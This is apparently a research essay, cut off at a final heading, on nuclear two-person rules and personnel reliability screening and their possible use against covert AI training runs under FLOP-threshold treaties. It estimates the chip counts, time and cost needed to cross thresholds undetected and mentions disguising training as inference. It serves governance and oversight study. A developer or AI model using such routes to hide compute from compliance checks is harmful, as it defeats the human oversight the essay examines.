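# Two-person rules and personnel reliability programs: from nuclear weapons custody to AI training runs

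## The problem of the trusted insider

The two-person rule and the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) are safeguards that the US armed forces apply to their own members who work with nuclear weapons. The two-person rule requires at least two authorized people, each able to detect a wrong act by the other, to be present for any sensitive action. Under the PRP, the Defense Department certifies people for nuclear weapons duties, evaluates them for as long as they hold those duties, and removes those who no longer qualify. Both safeguards took shape between the late 1950s and the early 1960s in response to the problem of the trusted insider. People who want to limit the development of artificial intelligence by law or treaty now face a version of the same problem.

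The people who guard a nuclear weapon, move it, test its wiring and load it onto an aircraft need access to it. That access is also most of what a wrongdoer needs. An insider is someone whose authorized access would let them misuse what the rules protect. Walls, guards and badges don't stop insiders because these measures are designed to let authorized people through.

In January 1958, an Air Force group that studied the safety of nuclear weapon systems was reviewing a warhead for the first US ballistic missiles. It added a standard paragraph to its proceedings saying that anyone who knew the warhead's circuits, and had some equipment, a little time and the intent, could set it off at full scale. The same was true of every other warhead the group had investigated. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) is a first-hand account by the engineer who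 briefed the group. Sandia is a US nuclear weapons laboratory, and this internal history became public after the National Security Archive, a research institute, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. The group concluded that physical security was the main deterrent. It seems odd that they stopped there, because the guards would let in the people most likely to know the circuits.

### Four threats

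Insiders can go wrong in several ways, and a safeguard that works well against one of them may be useless against another.

The Air Force group had in mind a lone insider who intends harm, tells nobody and chooses when to act. Until then, the insider has good reason to behave well, so colleagues who watch for odd conduct may see none.

An impaired or mistaken insider may intend no harm to anyone else. Stevens repeats a story from John Foster, a director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, who visited a military site and saw a technician probing a warhead's connector with a volt-ohm meter, apparently for an unauthorized circuit test. In 1958 a sergeant who maintained nuclear weapons threatened to fire a pistol at a bomb in a suicide attempt. According to Realtime 1960s' *Defense Department Orders Precautions*, a retelling of news from November 1962, his supervisors talked him out of it,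 and officials confirmed the incident only four years later. In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, shot himself in a guard tower at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, records that Jelly had behaved strangely for several weeks, talked about killing himself, and claimed to be the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. He held PRP certification when he died. Unlike a careful saboteur, a person in this state often shows signs that a colleague could notice and report.

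A group is harder to stop than one person because its members can cover for one another. The US Navy classes a submarine's missile fire-control technicians as holding "critical" positions, which means, as Abrams explains, that together with others they can cause the launch or use of a nuclear weapon. One of these technicians, Tommy Metcalf of the submarine *Alaska*, murdered an elderly couple in their home in July 1989. He was among the crew members who would have carried out an order to fire 24 Trident missiles. One safeguard against his misusing a missile was that he needed other people's help. Collusion, in which people whose job is to check each other knowingly cooperate, removes that safeguard.

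Finally, the leaders of an organization may order the act themselves. Subordinates who carry it out then break no rule that their superiors will enforce, and those who refuse may lose their careers. American nuclear command is the clearest example, and its designers intended this. Wellerstein (2016) points out in *The President and the Bomb* that commanders need a second person to launch nuclear weapons, but the president does not. He traces the arrangement to the 1940s, when civilian leaders insisted that using the bomb was a political decision and took that decision away from the generals. The system below the president exists to carry out an authenticated order within minutes. Wellerstein writes that Major Harold Hering lost his post in 1973 for asking how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The two officers in a launch crew can each make sure that the other does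 not fire without an order, but nobody expects them to judge whether the order is a good one.

### What each rule does about them

The two-person rule deals with the person who acts alone, whatever the motive. According to *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018), the Air Force's stated aim is that nobody working alone on a nuclear weapon or its critical parts should be able to carry out an "incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". That wording covers both honest mistakes and sabotage. The second person can step in, and knowing this may deter the first from trying. In some places equipment backs up the regulation, as in missile silos where the two launch keys are too far apart for one person to turn both. The rule is attractive partly because nobody has to guess a colleague's intentions. But it requires a second person who is awake, understands the work and will object, and it fails if that person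 has agreed to help.

The PRP tries to ensure that such people hold the jobs in the first place. *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), describes two processes: screening before a person takes up nuclear duties and continuous evaluation afterwards. The standards concern emotional stability, judgment, dependability, social adjustment and attitude. In 1990 the program covered about 66,500 people, 1,800 of them civilians. According to *DOD Instruction 5210.42*, The President and the Bomb's summary of the 2017 text, the department's current policy covers nuclear command and control systems and special nuclear material, the source of the weapons' explosive power, as well as the weapons themselves. Removal from the program is not a punishment, and the program encourages people to step aside temporarily when stress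 or illness might affect their judgment. These measures work rather well for impaired insiders but much less well for malicious ones, who will report nothing about themselves and may do very well in interviews.

Screening and the two-person rule therefore each make up for some of the other's weakness. Screening makes it more likely that the second person is reliable, and the second person is a safeguard when screening has missed something. Together they also make collusion less likely, though neither would stop two determined colleagues. They offer very little protection against leaders who order a violation. GAO notes that the commander at each base is responsible for the PRP, so the officer who decides who is reliable belongs to the same chain of command that would give the order.

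### How the rules arose

For the first decade of the nuclear age, the United States had a cruder kind of dual control. The military kept the non-nuclear parts of its bombs and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission kept the nuclear cores, so neither had a complete weapon. The civilian presence could be thin, according to Stevens, who describes the custodian of the cores at a storage site as a junior civil servant living as a guest on a military base. Still, anyone who wanted a working bomb had to get past two organizations with separate leadership.

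Two changes ended this separation. From late 1954, Stevens recounts, weapons went to many more sites and were kept at higher readiness, and military personnel ran the new storage sites. Designers also introduced the sealed-pit weapon, whose nuclear core stays inside it permanently. By the end of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency in January 1961, Wellerstein writes, the military held 90 percent of the weapons. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, recalled how little had replaced the old separation. In an essay quoted in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion* (2005), he wrote that American weapons had no safety locks until 1957, and that a single airman might sometimes have had access to a weapon.

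The record is thin, and accounts differ somewhat on who first proposed the two-person rule. Iklé credited his own study, which he said had recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls and that the weapons have coded locks. By his account, General Curtis LeMay then pushed every recommendation through. But Iklé was recalling his own achievement almost half a century later. Wellerstein's (2018) catalogue entry for Iklé's RAND memorandum of 15 October 1958, *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”*, mentions locks and sensors but no two-person rule. Stevens agrees that Iklé's report helped to bring about reliability screening and anticipated the coded lock, but he traces the two-person rule to Lieutenant Colonel John Rawlings, an early member of the Air Force safety study group. Rawlings had realized that hardware alone could never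 make weapons safe enough and that the design also had to include disciplined behaviour by the people handling them. Stevens considers this thinking crucial to both the rule and the screening program, but he relies on the memory of a Sandia colleague who sat on the group. An encyclopedia entry, *Nuclear War, Prevention of Accidental*, dates the rule to the late 1950s and describes it as part of an effort by civilians to regain control over the military. Wellerstein, who has studied nuclear command for years, lists the history of the rule among the things his entry still lacks.

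Two-person control can be dated fairly safely to the late 1950s, and it plausibly began with the Air Force and its advisers, but anything more exact would be a guess. In 1959, Strategic Air Command's bombers began to carry an early example, the War-Peace Switch, which was wired in series with the existing arming control but mounted away from it. A second crew member had to operate the switch to affirm the intent to release a nuclear bomb. Stevens explains that its designers worried about inadvertent release, so this piece of two-person control began as a defence against error.

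The PRP's origins are better documented. GAO says the department established it in the early 1960s. That fits the account in Realtime 1960s, in which the Pentagon ordered all the services in November 1962 to strictly screen anyone who might control or handle nuclear weapons. The stated worry was that emotionally unstable people might get near the weapons and set them off.

### Training runs and covert runs

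On some views, the dangerous thing in artificial intelligence is a computation. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data. During the run, a large number of chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers so that its output fits the data better. Engineers measure the size of a run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. They measure a chip's speed differently, in operations per second.

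A FLOP threshold is a training run size above which a law or agreement imposes duties or a ban. Some existing laws use one. Thresholds are appealing because a developer can estimate a run's size before it starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and because large runs leave physical traces. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) relies heavily on these traces. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organization that fears human extinction from AI far beyond human ability. The paper argues that AI chips are expensive and specialized, that their supply chain is concentrated, and that frontier work takes thousands of them. Inspectors can therefore hope to find the chips and check their use.

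Their draft of an international agreement, to be led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The limit is low enough that it would have banned the openly available models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by the estimates that Scher and colleagues cite. The researchers concede that nobody knows what size of run is dangerous. They also concede that better algorithms will get more capability out of the same computation, which is one reason they would restrict research too. They say the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

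The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. The limit is so low because even a small number of chips can complete a large run, given enough time. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its peak. If a run sustains half of that, 16 chips reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about two weeks and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about four years. About 230 chips would reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in a hundred days and would cost around $7 million, at the price Scher and colleagues give of about $500,000 for 16. Frontier work needs thousands of chips, so fewer people would have to run the smaller installation and keep quiet about it.

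A covert run is a training run that a law or agreement forbids or requires to be declared, and that someone hides from the people who check compliance. A developer could hide the chips, or use chips that inspectors know about and lie about the work, for example by passing off training as inference, the everyday running of a finished model. An engineer who lets a job exceed the threshold by mistake and reports it has broken a rule but has not conducted a covert run, because the engineer hid nothing.

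All four threats can in principle lead to a covert run, but they are not equally worrying. An engineer might misuse an employer's chips, alone or with a few colleagues. But Scher and colleagues mainly want to rule out a secret project by one of the parties to the agreement, and such a project would normally have the backing of the people in charge. The nuclear rules protect least against this threat, so it is uncertain whether borrowing from them would help.

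Applied to AI, the two-person rule would take the form of co-authorization, under which an action cannot start until a second, designated person also approves it. That person would be a compliance officer, placed in the developer to check that it obeys the law or agreement and required to report violations. The proposal being tested is that if no training run above a legal FLOP threshold could start until a compliance officer had also approved it, anyone who wanted a covert run would need an accomplice, meaning a second person who knowingly helps with the violation rather than one who is deceived, careless or absent.

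## What counts as two-person control

The two-person rule requires more than the presence of two people. The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (AFI 91-104, 2013) contains the most compact definition, much of which concerns which two people count. The Air Force calls the rule the Two-Person Concept and enforces it in no-lone zones, areas where at least two authorized people must be present during any operation or task. Every unit with a nuclear mission must identify its zones, control entry to them and enforce the rule inside. The rule covers nuclear weapons, their delivery systems, and "critical components", a category that includes missile guidance sets.

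In March 2020 the Air Force merged AFI 91-104 and several related instructions into a single longer one, *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020). Under both the old and new texts, service members who break the two-person provisions violate Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, which covers disobeying orders and regulations. All the services follow a shorter version of the rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), which requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon. They must be able to detect incorrect or unauthorized procedures in the task and must understand the safety and security requirements that apply. The higher-level Air Force policy directive, *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026), dates from January 2026, so the program is still current.

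The stated aim became more modest. In 2013, it was still to prevent anyone working alone from doing anything wrong. In the amended successor, U.S. Air Force (2020), it is to "minimize and detect opportunities" for a wrong act. The document includes no reason for the change, and its glossary is still worded in absolute terms. The newer wording is closer to what a second person can achieve. That person can be distracted or fooled by a clever colleague, so their presence can't make a wrong act impossible.

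### The five conditions

A Two-Person Concept team consists of at least two people, each of whom must:

1. hold PRP certification (newer documents call the program the Personnel Reliability Assurance Program);
2. know the nuclear surety requirements of the task, "surety" being the military's word for safety, security and control taken together;
3. be able to promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure;
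4. have completed nuclear surety training;
5. have a designation to perform the task.

A clerk could check three of these conditions from a file containing the certificate, training record and duty roster. The ability to detect a wrong act is harder to establish because it depends on both the person and the task. The same sergeant may meet this condition when the job is to move a weapon on a trailer but not when it is to replace an electrical part. The rest of the rule depends on this condition, because the first person can carry out a wrong act in full view of a second person who doesn't recognize it as wrong.

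Team members must also detect an incorrect procedure promptly, because they have a duty to take immediate steps to prevent or stop it and to report deviations to a supervisor at once. These duties last until authorized personnel relieve them or they have secured the weapon. A member who works out an hour later what a colleague did can help investigators but has not met the requirement.

It is less clear how the Air Force knows that a person can detect a given error. Under the 2020 instruction, a unit's commander authorizes team members and their supervisor verifies that they meet the conditions. Everyone takes instructor-led training before starting nuclear work and again every 15 months, with a closed-book test of at least 20 questions and a pass mark of 80 percent. But the compulsory topics are mostly general, such as security requirements, mishap reporting, radiation and the two-person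 rule itself, so a good score doesn't show that someone would notice a wire in the wrong socket. The two-person provisions set no separate test of error detection, so the supervisor has to judge whether someone meets this condition, the most important of the five.

### Opportunity is enough

U.S. Air Force personnel must report a violation whenever somebody alone in a no-lone zone had the opportunity to tamper with or damage a weapon, its delivery system or a critical component. The Air Force's 2020 glossary defines opportunity as the time and physical proximity needed to do either, and tampering as *knowingly* performing an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure. A violation therefore does not depend on motive or on whether any tampering took place. A technician who spends ten minutes alone beside an open access panel has been part of a violation even if they only read a magazine.

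A rule based on opportunity is sensible because people can enforce it. A careful saboteur leaves nothing to see, and investigators can rarely reconstruct what somebody intended, but they can usually find out who was where and for how long. The rule also rightly requires proof that a component is sound, rather than proof that someone tampered with it. If two-person control of a critical component lapses, the Air Force has to verify again that the component works as certified before using it. If the unit stored the component improperly, and an investigation can't positively rule out tampering, the component loses its certification.

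The definition has two awkward consequences. First, the number of reported violations measures how often weapons were exposed to a lone individual, and gives almost no information about how often anyone has tampered with one. Second, the definition does not cover collusion. If two qualified people sabotage a weapon together, they break many other rules but not the two-person rule, because neither was ever alone.

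### When one person may be alone after all

AFI 91-104 allowed a deviation if the safety rules for a particular weapon system authorized it, or if an emergency posed an immediate threat to people's safety or to the security of a weapon. The Air Force adds that war plan exercises are not emergencies, presumably because a unit might be tempted to treat them as such during a demanding exercise.

The Department of Defense's manual allows personnel to depart from the safety rules in an emergency. For example, an airman can be excused for dragging a weapon clear of a storage building fire alone. Even in an emergency, however, personnel may not expend a nuclear weapon without a valid, properly authenticated order.

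The 2020 instruction added a third, narrow deviation for maintenance at the underground centers from which crews control land-based missiles. It replaces a second watcher with locks and other safeguards. The maintenance team first removes all critical components from the center. Two approved combination locks then secure the entrance, and a single qualified person watches a door. In one version, the watcher knows one combination and the maintenance team knows the other. The team also puts a numbered wire seal on the door and confirms the number with people at another site, both when it applies the seal and when it breaks it. Supervisors issue the seals daily, and nobody may keep spares on the site, because someone could use a spare to reseal the door after opening it. In the other version, the watcher knows neither combination, and the members of the maintenance team split the two among themselves.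 In both versions, no single team member may know both combinations. Any departure from these details is a violation.

The Air Force lets one person stand alone at a sensitive door as long as that person can't open it. Similarly, one approved way to secure an unoccupied storage vault is to put two padlocks on every entrance, so that no individual can open both, and to install motion detectors that report to a remote station where somebody is always on duty.

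### Who may pair with whom

Some pairings are unacceptable even if they meet the five conditions. People with interim certification, which lets them start nuclear duties before their screening is complete, may team up with a fully certified colleague but not with each other. An interim-certified pilot also may not fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons, because there is no second person aboard. The Air Force evidently accepts less certainty about one team member's reliability, but not about both.

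Entry controllers, who decide who may enter a no-lone zone, are under the two-person rule themselves and may not form a team with anyone inside. The instruction doesn't explain why, but two reasons seem plausible. A controller at the door can't see what someone at the weapon is doing. And if the controller could count as the second member, a technician who wanted to be alone with a weapon would only have to win over the person who let him in.

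The 2020 rules also exclude people because of what they know. Nobody with "Sigma 14" access may belong to a team that might have access to a nuclear weapon. Sigma 14 is the Energy Department's category for information about how someone could defeat a weapon's protections against unauthorized detonation. The Air Force keeps these people away from the weapons even though the government trusts them with the information. Foreign nationals, by contrast, may serve on teams at allied bases that hold American weapons, if their own country screens them to an equivalent standard.

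The Defense Department also tells units to use no more people in a nuclear operation than the work requires. Each person beyond the required minimum of two adds oversight, but also adds the risk that comes with another insider.

None of the five conditions concerns independence, the degree to which the second person's judgment, knowledge and interests do not depend on the first person or on a common superior. The two members of a team may be close friends, one may write the other's performance report, and both normally answer to the same commander. A young airman may see that a senior sergeant has skipped a step and say nothing. The Air Force addresses this through the duty to intervene, backed by the threat of punishment, but does nothing about the relationship between the two people. It does occasionally require different people to check the work. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for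 the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) assigns the last inspection before a simulated launch test on a missile to a pair who were not on the maintenance team that prepared it.

### Seals

Because people go off shift, the Air Force backs up their watching with seals. The simplest is a piece of soft metal on a wire that runs through a switch, cover or handle, crimped with a die that leaves a distinctive mark. A newer type locks itself, can't be reopened, and carries a unique serial number. Anyone who throws the switch or lifts the cover has to break the wire or the seal. Units may use these wire seals only inside no-lone zones. The National Security Agency develops more elaborate devices, which the Air Force calls tamper detection indicators, that reveal whether someone has activated a component or reached its interior.

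The protection a seal gives depends on who can obtain and install new ones. Only a two-person team may install a seal or verify that it is intact, and the people who store and account for seals and dies may not install them. Someone who wanted to open a panel secretly would therefore need one person to supply a replacement seal and another to keep quiet while it was fitted. In a missile launch center, a two-person team inspects the seals on the launch panel and about ten other items at every crew change, and at least once every 24 hours. If all the seals on an item are broken or in doubt, two people must keep it under continuous control until the seals are restored or replaced.

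Seals reveal tampering only after it has happened, so they deter a person who hopes to go undetected but not one who expects to finish before the next inspection. The Air Force does not let a tamper detection indicator replace two people when a live code that nobody can overwrite passes through a device. A broken seal would show that someone had been inside, but whoever had read the code would still have it.

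### Three cases

The definition looks firm until someone tries to apply it to a particular pair of people.

**A partner who does not understand the task.** Suppose a technician is replacing a part inside a missile, and the second person present is a guard who holds PRP certification, has passed the surety test and is on the roster, but has no idea what the part does. This is not two-person control under AFI 91-104, because the guard can't promptly detect an incorrect act. The technician has had an opportunity to tamper, and the unit should report a violation. This conclusion depends on counting the technician as "lone", a term the instruction does not define. But if the guard's presence were enough, the condition about detection would be redundant.

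A partner who understands most of the task is a harder case. He would notice if the technician removed the wrong part, but not if she set the right part slightly wrong. The ability to detect a wrong act comes in degrees, but the instruction treats it as something a person either has or lacks. Someone who plans such an act will choose one that the partner is likely to miss.

The two-person rule allows some breaks in observation. If more than two people are controlling a zone, one of them may go into a lavatory or another closed compartment, provided that nobody could reach a weapon or component from there and the others know where that person is and why. Team members may also lose sight of each other when the work makes it unsafe or physically impossible to keep watching. A momentary breach is not a violation if nobody had an opportunity to do anything wrong.

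The answer again depends on opportunity, meaning who could reach what and for how long. In a team of exactly two, when one person steps behind a partition, both are unobserved. The person behind the partition may be unable to do any harm there, but the one left at the weapon can. No time limit defines "briefly", and the people best placed to judge whether the absence was brief enough are the two whom the rule is meant to check.

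Two officers must be on duty in a missile launch center, but the U.S. Air Force's missile safety rules let one of them sleep. During that time, locks and seals provide much of the protection that a second alert officer would. Both officers must be awake and able to detect an unauthorized act as soon as someone unlocks the container holding the authenticators used to check orders, the blast door is unsecured, the seals on a sealed item are in doubt, or a code is compromised.

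Someone who does not meet the five conditions may enter a no-lone zone to perform a specific task, such as repairing a crane, but only if a two-person team escorts him. The visitor never counts toward the two. One escort is not enough, because he would be the only qualified person in the zone and the visitor couldn't check him. In 2013 the Air Force wrote that escorts "should" be capable of detecting incorrect acts, and in 2020 it changed "should" to "must". This requirement is hard to meet when the visitor is a specialist, because the unit probably invited him to do a job its own people couldn't.

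The sleeping officer must also return to watch when a launch center has visitors. A few senior people, including the wing commander and the commander of the squadron that owns the center, can be exempt from this rule. The exemption applies only if the senior visitor is PRP-certified, is the only visitor, knows none of the current unlock codes, and has never had access to the studies of how someone might launch a missile without authority.

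### Launch as a joint action

In maintenance work, the second person watches the first, who could usually do the job alone and often does most of it. Missile launch equipment, by contrast, takes more than one person to operate.

A two-officer crew in an underground launch control center operates Minuteman III missiles, the only land-based long-range missiles that the United States keeps in service. An order to launch arrives as an encrypted emergency action message, which both officers must authenticate before they send either the command to enable the missiles or the command to launch them. Until then, the switches for both commands stay in their resting position. As Wellerstein points out, the launch keys are too far apart for one officer to turn both, so one person can't launch a missile alone, even if the other is asleep or dead. The safety rules also limit two timers on what they call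 cooperative enabling to one second and four seconds. The rules don't explain the timers, but such short limits suggest that the operators must act almost together.

If two officers conspire to launch, crews elsewhere in the squadron can still cancel their command. At least two launch centers must normally be able to monitor every missile in the squadron and inhibit it, meaning cancel a launch command. A command from only one center starts a "one-vote" timer that delays the launch. Judging by the name, a matching command from a second center counts as a second vote and removes the wait. The Air Force must set the timer to at least 30 minutes so that other crews have time to notice the command and inhibit it. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorized command must start inhibiting it immediately.

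The squadron therefore has two kinds of joint control. A launch needs either two votes, which means another crew has agreed, or one vote and an expired timer, which means only that no other crew has objected. Requiring agreement is much the stronger protection, because nothing happens if the other crews are absent, confused or asleep. With the timer, their silence lets the launch go ahead, so the protection depends on another crew being alert and able to communicate when it is needed. The planners probably accepted this because an enemy attack might destroy all the launch centers but one, and they wanted the survivors to be able to carry out an order.

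The Air Force requires extra safeguards when a launch center could send a command that a missile would accept and no other center could monitor and inhibit that missile. Either someone must go to the silo and lock the missile in a safe position, or the remaining center must change how it works. In the second case, the crew installs a launch panel that carries only the code for inhibiting missiles and gets rid of the launch codes, and both officers stay awake. In a crisis, higher headquarters may let the launch codes remain or return. Because no other center can provide a check, the center then moves to a crew of four, at least two of whom must be awake, and both pairs must authenticate an order before anyone acts on it.

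Submarines can't rely on neighbours in the same way, because a submarine on patrol tries to stay hidden. Instead, a launch requires many members of the crew. In outline, officers authenticate the order together, the captain turns a key that gives permission to fire, and the weapons officer pulls a trigger in another compartment while technicians prepare the missiles. This fits Abrams's description of the fire-control technicians, whose positions are critical because of what they could do with others. A rogue technician, or even a rogue captain, would need to recruit or deceive several colleagues. Deception may be the greater danger, because submariners are used to acting on what the captain announces and most of them never see the message containing the order.

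### A code held elsewhere

A permissive action link is a device in or on a nuclear weapon system that prevents arming or launch until someone inserts a particular code. People at the weapon who don't have the code can't arm or launch it, however many of them agree. The Department of Defense's manual describes related systems for other parts of the force. Bombs and cruise missiles aboard strategic bombers need specific codes before their arming circuits will work, and long-range land-based missiles need them before launch. The passage on these systems mentions no equivalent for submarine missiles. Where a crew can fire without a code from outside, preventing an unauthorized launch depends entirely on requiring several people to act together.

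According to the manual, coded devices in a warhead only "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. The delay is meant to last until somebody recovers the weapon. Someone with a stolen weapon, a workshop and enough time might get around the lock, so some warheads also have features that can detect attempted tampering and disable critical parts.

Relying on codes means trusting the people who make, carry and install them. The missile safety rules forbid any individual, or any courier or installation team, from holding at one time codes and devices that together reveal what is needed to enable or launch a weapon. Someone who has had access to a particular check number for a missile's computer may not enter that missile's silo until the computer has calculated the number itself and others have verified it. The 2020 glossary has two terms for such restrictions. Split knowledge keeps the complete information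 in a component from an individual "or two-person concept team". Split handling limits physical access in the same way when designers have divided the launch function between different components.

These passages are the clearest sign that the Air Force does not consider two people enough for everything. It accepts that a colluding pair could do harm during most work on a weapon, but it controls the information that would allow a launch so that even a colluding pair would lack something they needed.

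Presence, joint action and a withheld code are therefore different protections, although people often call all of them two-person control. If a capable saboteur's partner wanders off and the partner's presence is the only protection, the saboteur can carry on, and the rule fails without any outward sign. If the act requires two people acting together, the saboteur is stuck until the partner returns. If it requires a code from headquarters, the saboteur needs that code whether or not the partner is there. When the partner is there and has agreed to help, presence gives no protection, and joint action gives none unless it also involves people outside the conspiracy. A withheld code still gives protection until the conspirators defeat the device that requires it.

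The ranking is nearly reversed for honest mistakes. A watchful colleague is the best defence against a technician connecting the wrong cable. Two people who both misread an order can still turn their keys together, and a code lock on the warhead doesn't stop someone from dropping it. The protections also differ in how likely they are to block legitimate work. A person who only has to watch rarely blocks it, but a missing second operator or a code that fails to arrive can, which is a serious problem for a force that expects to come under attack. This is presumably why the military uses all three and relies most heavily on codes where an unauthorized act would be worst.

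### Authority and ability

All of these controls guard against *unauthorized* acts, and in nuclear operations, whether an act is authorized depends on who ordered it. One of the four standards that every US nuclear weapon system must meet is to prevent deliberate arming, launching or release "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". The Department of Energy is responsible for the design of the weapons, and its *Security and Use Control Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* calls for measures that ensure authorized use when the proper authority directs it and protect against deliberate unauthorized acts. Two officers who turn their keys are doing their duty if the proper authority ordered it and committing a grave crime if not, even though they make the same movements.

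Authority is the right to order an act, and ability is the means to carry it out. American practice deliberately separates the two. The president has the authority to order a nuclear strike but can't launch a missile personally, while the crews have most of the ability and no authority. The second officer, the other capsules, the seals and the codes all exist to stop people with ability from acting without authority, not to restrain the president.

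Major Hering was training for missile duty when he asked about the president's sanity. He and his partner would each have authenticated a launch order, so each would have known with some confidence that it was genuine. But authentication shows where an order came from, not the state of mind of the person who gave it, and the missile safety rules include no step at which either officer considers that. The Air Force would have required both officers to hold PRP certification, which depends partly on emotional stability and judgment, but nobody certifies the president.

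An officer who refuses to turn a key is disobeying orders, which is different from exercising a power to withhold consent. Enough refusals would stop a launch, but an officer who refuses has broken the rules and can expect punishment, and other capsules can send the command instead. The power to inhibit a launch doesn't give crews a right to withhold consent either. The rules direct crews to use it against commands that appear to be unauthorized, and a president's authenticated order is the standard example of an authorized command.

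Defenders of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike can argue that a second official with a veto might be unreachable, or hesitate, in the few minutes before incoming missiles arrived. They can also argue that if that official were a general, the military would regain some of the control over nuclear use that civilian leaders took from it in the 1940s. Critics answer that few decisions could matter more, and that this is the one place in the system where no second person checks for a breakdown or bad judgment. Much of the disagreement is about speed, since the case for acting alone is strongest when an attack is already under way and weakens considerably when the president wants to strike first and there is time to consult. The two-person rule doesn't resolve this disagreement because it applies only after the president has decided.

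Other arrangements are possible. In January 2003 India's government announced that only a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, could authorize the use of nuclear weapons. This formally gives the authority to a group, but the announcement did not set out how the council would decide, so a dominant prime minister might still get his way. The United States itself shares control over the weapons it keeps for allied aircraft in Europe. Under the Department of Defense's manual, the American unit guarding them may hand them over only after a valid order arrives through two channels, apparently the US one and NATO's. The Americans have the bombs and the allies have the aircraft and pilots, so either side can stop a joint mission by withholding what it controls, without disobeying a superior.

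The same distinction applies to a compliance officer who co-authorizes training runs. If the officer's job is to confirm that the right executive approved a run, the officer is in the same position as a launch crew and can stop a rogue engineer but not the executive. To stop a run that the executive wants, the officer would need authority that the executive did not grant and cannot revoke.

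## How nuclear staff are screened and watched

Only people certified under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) count toward a two-person team, so the two-person rule depends on the judgment behind each certification. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015) sets the rules for certification. The department last amended this manual in May 2022, only to update references and office names. Now called the Department of War, it still listed the manual as current in July 2026 in its official *DoW Manuals & Publications*. The services add their own details. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) puts security forces under a separate but similar program for people who carry weapons, and everyone else in nuclear duties under the PRP.

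### Getting certified

Suppose the Air Force wants to assign a technician, Sergeant Lee, to a unit that replaces short-lived parts in nuclear warheads. The first step is to classify the job, because every position in the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) is either critical or controlled. A position is critical if its holder has access to a weapon and knows enough to do something to it that normal monitoring could miss and that could arm, detonate, disable or degrade it. Positions are also critical if their holders can cause a launch, directly or indirectly, or handle launch codes and authenticators. A position is controlled if its holder has access without that knowledge, as a crane operator does, or guards weapons or the entrances to them. Clerks and cooks without access are not in the program.

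Lee's job counts as critical. The distinction reflects the same worry as the two-person rule's condition about detecting a wrong act, because the people who most need screening are those who could do something their colleagues wouldn't notice.

Investigators then look into her background. A critical position normally requires eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, based on an investigation completed within the last five years, while Secret is enough for a controlled position. Everyone in the program is reinvestigated every five years, and some people in nuclear command and control also take random polygraph tests. If the unit needs her before the investigation is finished, she may start on an interim certificate, with the limits on pairing described earlier.

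Medical staff review the candidate's health records, including those on mental health. A "competent medical authority", a clinician specially trained for the role, decides which facts bear on her reliability and passes them on. If the records are adequate, nobody has to examine her, and she sees a mental health specialist only if something suggests the need. Abrams listed several recommendations that the department had not adopted by 1991, including a physician's examination of every candidate and standardized psychological tests. The current manual doesn't require either.

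A certifying official judges whether a candidate is reliable enough for duty under the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). He reads her personnel file and interviews her in person. The interview must be separate from any routine briefing for newcomers. He explains why the work matters, what the standards are, and what she will have to report about herself and her colleagues. She must also take drug tests and show that she can learn to do the job well.

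The official then makes what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment". It covers nine subjects, including money, crime, alcohol, mental health and the misuse of computer systems, and the manual lists mitigating conditions for each. Unpaid debts count against Lee, but less so if they came from a divorce or a medical emergency. A few findings exclude a candidate automatically, such as drug trafficking, severe substance use disorder, or ever having taken a drug that could cause flashbacks. A candidate is also excluded automatically if the certifying official has lost confidence in their reliability, so the detailed criteria do little to limit the official's power to reject people.

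### Staying certified

A person can pass every check and deteriorate later. Abrams (1986), in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes a 1963 observation that the most dangerous situations in the Navy had involved people who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when they began sensitive duties. The work itself can also harm staff. In the 1980s, missile crews spent up to a year of a four-year tour in underground launch centers. Submarine crews lived on an 18-hour cycle that the body can't adjust to, and many had insomnia and impaired coordination.

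The certifying official must therefore have enough personal contact with certified subordinates to keep judging them, on and off duty. Members agree to let the official and the medical authority see their police, employment, credit and health records. The Department of the Air Force requires every certified service member to take a drug test each calendar year. Clinicians must notify the official immediately if they prescribe a psychoactive, narcotic or sedating drug that could impair a member's critical decisions. Lee must tell a clinic that she is in the program before it treats her, and report any outside treatment, including online appointments, that might affect her reliability. If she spends more than 60 days where nobody can evaluate her, the Air Force screens the records from her absence and the official interviews her again before she resumes nuclear duties.

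Members must also report behavior or circumstances that might affect their own reliability or a colleague's. Under the Air Force's rules, failing to report may cast doubt on a member's own reliability. The second person therefore has more to watch for. Lee's partner should notice if she connects the wrong cable, and also if she starts to smell of alcohol in the mornings.

### Suspension, removal and return

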